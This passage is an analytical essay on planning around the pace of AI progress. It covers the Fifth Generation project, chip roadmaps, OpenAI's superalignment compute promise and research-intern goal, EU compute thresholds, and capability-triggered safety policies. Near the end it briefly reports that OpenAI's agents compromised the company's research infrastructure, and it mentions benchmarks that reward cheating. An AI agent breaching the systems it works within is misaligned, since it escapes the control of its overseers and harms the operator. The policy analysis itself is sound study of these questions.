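Part of the American programme's political appeal came from Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year government effort begun in 1982 to build parallel computers that reasoned using formal logic. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives its budget as ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million at 130 yen to the dollar, and its staff as around 100 young engineers. A dollar cost well over 200 yen in the project's first few years, so the money spent then was worth considerably fewer dollars than the 130-yen rate implies.

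The project met its main technical target of building a machine that could perform 100 million logical inferences a second. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, called the project an outstanding success. He believed it had achieved all its core milestones, but he was relying on his general impression and thought it meaningless to check the original targets one by one. Bibel, a German computer scientist, had shared the project's vision since 1979 and admitted that this might bias him.

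Even he judged the economic impact to be "probably close to zero" at the time. He said many people considered the project a failure because its first report had, for political reasons, described a future of machines that handled human knowledge, and the public took this vision for the target. *Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996) similarly argues that critics who complained about the lack of commercial results were applying the wrong test, because the government had meant to fund basic research for the world's benefit. That defence is partly fair, but a project's backers can nearly always call it a success if they win support with one goal and judge the results against another.

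Some of the project's trouble came from an assumption about the pace of progress. It built specialised computers for its logic language while ordinary computers kept improving. If ordinary machines double in speed every 18 months, a specialised machine designed to be ten times as fast would lose its lead during five years of development. Bibel conceded that faster ordinary machines might still cancel out the benefit of specialisation, though he expected specialised ones to win eventually.

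According to *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, the project had three stages, and its managers were to plan each one in detail only at the end of the stage before, with a budget that depended on results. This was a sensible way to adjust plans, but it didn't lead them to reconsider the bet on logic and specialised hardware. Reviews between stages help only if the reviewers are willing to question the most important assumption, and Bibel saw keeping long-range goals unchanged as one of the project's virtues.

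The project probably affected progress abroad more than its planners had intended. Bibel credits it with prompting new research institutes and programmes in the United States and Europe. Japan gained little commercially, but countries that feared its plan would succeed spent more on research.

### Semiconductor roadmaps

Chip manufacturers had more success with shared dates. From the early 1990s, the American industry published roadmaps of what each future generation of chips would require, and the roadmaps became international later that decade. A chip factory needs machines, chemicals and design software from hundreds of suppliers. A lens supplier has to start work years before anyone can use its lenses, and it will invest only if it expects everyone else to be ready at the same time.

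The roadmaps gave suppliers a reason to expect that, which helped the industry meet the dates. Some dates even proved too late, because companies treated the roadmaps as schedules to beat. Early editions expected a new generation of chips about every three years, but for a while the interval fell to about two.

The shared assumption first failed because of physical limits. The 2001 roadmap projected that processors would run at nearly 29 gigahertz in 2016. Clock speeds stopped rising quickly around 2005 because faster chips produced too much heat, and a typical desktop processor in 2016 ran at around 4 gigahertz. The number of transistors on a chip continued to grow, so manufacturers added more processors to each chip instead. Companies also planned to move to larger silicon wafers around 2012 but later gave up. The last international roadmap of this kind came out in 2016, when only a handful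 of companies could still afford to make the most advanced chips.

The roadmaps' tables marked in red every requirement for which nobody yet knew a manufacturable solution, a practice that AI plans could easily copy. Readers could see which dates depended on ordinary engineering and which on a discovery. DARPA's 1983 plan, by comparison, scheduled a 10,000-word speech system and a vehicle that understood its surroundings for 1992, both with the same confidence.

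### OpenAI's superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It called the work superalignment and promised it "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years".

Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received this computing power and got far less, from a budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Quartz, relaying the same reporting, adds that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. According to one source, OpenAI never made clear whether the promise meant 20 per cent in each of the four years or 5 per cent a year. By May 2024, about ten months into the four-year plan, both of the team's leaders had resigned, and OpenAI had dissolved the team and moved its work into other research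 (Goldman 2024, citing Bloomberg).

These accounts depend on unnamed sources, but the wording of the promise was a problem even if they are wrong. It fixed the amount at a share of what OpenAI had in 2023, just as the company was beginning to expand very quickly. At the end of that year OpenAI had computing capacity equal to about 103,000 H100 chips. If that is roughly what it had "secured", 20 per cent would be 20,600 chips. By the end of 2025 the company had the equivalent of 1.7 million, so a team that received the full amount every year would have had

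20,600/1,700,000 ≈ 1.2%

of OpenAI's computing power, or 0.3 per cent on the less generous reading. The true base may have been larger, because "secured" could include capacity that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. A promise of a fixed share of each year's computing power would have kept up with the company's growth, whatever the rate turned out to be.

### OpenAI's dated research goals

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he believed the company would have an automated research intern by September 2026, according to The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*. In July 2026, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, said he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks.

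On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the goal. OpenAI itself judged whether it had done so, and in the same announcement it defined a research intern as a system that can complete clearly specified research work under human direction, including some work that would take an experienced researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a pass mark, such as the share of these tasks the system must complete or how much help it may have.

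Without one, outsiders can accept that OpenAI's systems do useful research and still disagree about whether the company met its goal. People had to step in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and those tasks are much shorter than the few days in the definition. But human interns need help too, and a system that works "under human direction" doesn't have to finish tasks without help.

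OpenAI's next goal is to build, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision. This goal is even harder to check. To make it testable, OpenAI could say now how long the tasks will be, how often the system must succeed without help, and who will choose the tasks. If it waits until 2028, it will be able to choose a definition that its system satisfies.

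The date also affects how the company behaves. Managers who expect an automated researcher in 2028 have a reason to spend more on AI labour and less on hiring, which may bring the goal closer. Safety concerns could delay it. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, at the time of the September announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. If OpenAI misses the date because it slowed down on purpose, the delay will be poor evidence of how hard the research was.

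### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators make assumptions about the pace of progress when they write a technical threshold into law. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model for serious dangers and reporting incidents. When legislators agreed on the figure in late 2023, only a few models exceeded it.

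A compute threshold is useful because developers can calculate training compute before they start, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. But the threshold stays fixed while the field changes.

The number of models that exceed 10^25 operations is growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) extends trends from 2017 to 2023 and forecasts, with 90 per cent confidence, that 103 to 306 models will have passed this threshold by the end of 2028. The true number may be higher, because the database behind the forecast includes only notable models. If reviewing each model took one person half a year, a regulator would need 52 to 153 years of staff time. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove only a little more than half of the work, since the forecast for that threshold is 45 to 148 models.

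Meanwhile, as training methods improve, developers can train capable models using less compute than the threshold. The table shows how much compute a developer would need in 2028 to match a model that took 10^25 operations in 2024.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Compute needed in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 2.5x | 2.6 × 10^23 |
| 3x | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| 10x | 1.0 × 10^21 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a developer could stay far below the threshold and match a model that had been at the threshold four years earlier. The law would cover hundreds of models while missing others that were just as capable. Legislators might not mind if society had become better at handling that level of capability by then, but the threshold doesn't depend on whether it has.

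Alternatively, the threshold could move with the largest training run, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. That would keep the regulator's workload steadier, but it would also exempt models that were risky enough to regulate a few years earlier, because larger ones had appeared. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can change the figure without a new law and can designate individual models below it, but both powers depend on officials noticing the problem in time.

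### One plan at three speeds

A planner who doesn't trust any single rate can check how a plan would turn out under several. Suppose that a government agency wants a safety test for AI systems that can do a week's work, or 40 hours, with an 80 per cent success rate. Recruiting staff and building the test will take 18 months, and work starts in December 2026. METR reported an 80 per cent time horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026, so reaching 40 hours takes

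log2(40/3.1) ≈ 3.7

doublings. The slow case in the table uses the doubling time that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model gives if compute grows only 2x a year. The expected case uses the long-run trend of seven months, and the fast case uses the pace since 2024.

| Case | Doubling time | Systems reach 40 hours | Test is ready | Time horizon at which work should start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 13.6 months | July 2030 | 25 months early | 16 hours |
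| Expected | 7 months | July 2028 | 1 month early | 6.7 hours |
| Fast | 4 months | August 2027 | 10 months late | 1.8 hours |

The plan looks fine in the expected case, but the fast case is also plausible, since it only continues the recent trend. Being early would do less harm than being late, but in the slow case the agency would pay its staff for two more years before the systems arrived. By then the test might suit a kind of AI that nobody used any more.

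The exercise shows which decisions depend on the rate of progress, but not how likely each case is. Recruiting people who understand AI systems is worthwhile in all three cases, but buying expensive equipment for one particular test may not be. A planner can also choose the wrong range. For example, three rates taken from the same trend would all have given wrong predictions of processor speeds after 2005.

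### Acting when a capability appears

The agency could wait for a trigger, such as a system reaching a certain time horizon, instead of guessing a date. Many AI companies' safety policies work this way, committing the company to stronger protection once a model can do something dangerous, whenever that happens.

A trigger doesn't remove the need to think about the rate, because preparation takes time. If the target horizon is H, preparation takes L months and horizons double every D months, work has to start when the horizon reaches

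H/2^(L/D)

The last column of the table comes from this formula. With 18 months of preparation, the right trigger ranges from 1.8 to 16 hours depending on the rate of progress, so an agency that picked 6.7 hours, the trigger for the expected case, would start preparing too late if progress were fast. If results also take three months to arrive, the trigger in the expected case has to drop from 6.7 to 5 hours.

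Capabilities can also jump past a trigger. The record for the 80 per cent time horizon went from 1.5 to 3.1 hours in the spring of 2026, so an agency that planned to start when the record reached 1.8 hours would have started at 3.1 hours, about three months too late for the fast case.

The most effective remedy is to leave less of the work until after the trigger. Suppose recruiting takes 12 of the 18 months and the agency starts it at once. Only the six months of building the test would then remain, and a trigger of 14 hours would be early enough in all three cases. In the fast case, however, systems would reach 14 hours by about February 2027, before the new staff were ready, so the agency would need a way to gain time, such as the power to delay a model's release.

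OpenAI's use of a trigger in the summer of 2026 shows both an advantage and a limit of the approach. On 7 August, the company had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety policy, so it restricted Astra to more secure research systems. OpenAI reports that the computing power going to reinforcement learning and related work on Astra-class models fell 59.2 per cent in the following week. The company acted without waiting for proof, which is an advantage when a test might take weeks. But it acted 18 days after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI doesn't say whether Astra was responsible, but a company can't rely on a capability test for a warning before something goes wrong.

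Total research hardly slowed down either. Work on other models grew 17.2 per cent in the same week and made up for about 85 per cent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the combined computing power, so the total fell by only about 2 per cent. The restriction may still have kept one dangerous model in a safer place, which was its purpose. A trigger meant to slow AI progress as a whole would have to limit the use of the freed computing power.

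Early indicators can give more warning than a formal trigger. OpenAI noticed that researchers were posting fewer requests for technical help in an internal channel, and one team stopped holding office hours because attendance had fallen. Such signs take almost no effort to collect and can appear before anyone has designed a proper test. But they are ambiguous, since people might stop asking for help because the tools have improved or because they have given up on getting an answer. Large chip orders are also useful because they come months or years before the models the chips will train, although they show only what a company hopes to do.

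Indicators can also become less useful over time. A plan that depends on a single benchmark with faulty problems, such as SWE-bench Verified, may require a score that no system will ever reach without cheating.

A company can also weaken its own triggers. OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its safety policy tracks, so an extremely persuasive model would no longer trigger that policy. The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such changes can be reasonable, because a threshold written years in advance may turn out to measure the wrong thing. But the pressure to relax a threshold is greatest when a valuable model is about to cross it, and the people deciding usually want to release the model.

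Outside control makes a trigger harder to weaken but also harder to fix. A company can correct a badly chosen threshold in a week, while a legislature may take years. A workable compromise is to let experts change the technical test, provided that they publish the reason and that no change applies to a model already in training.
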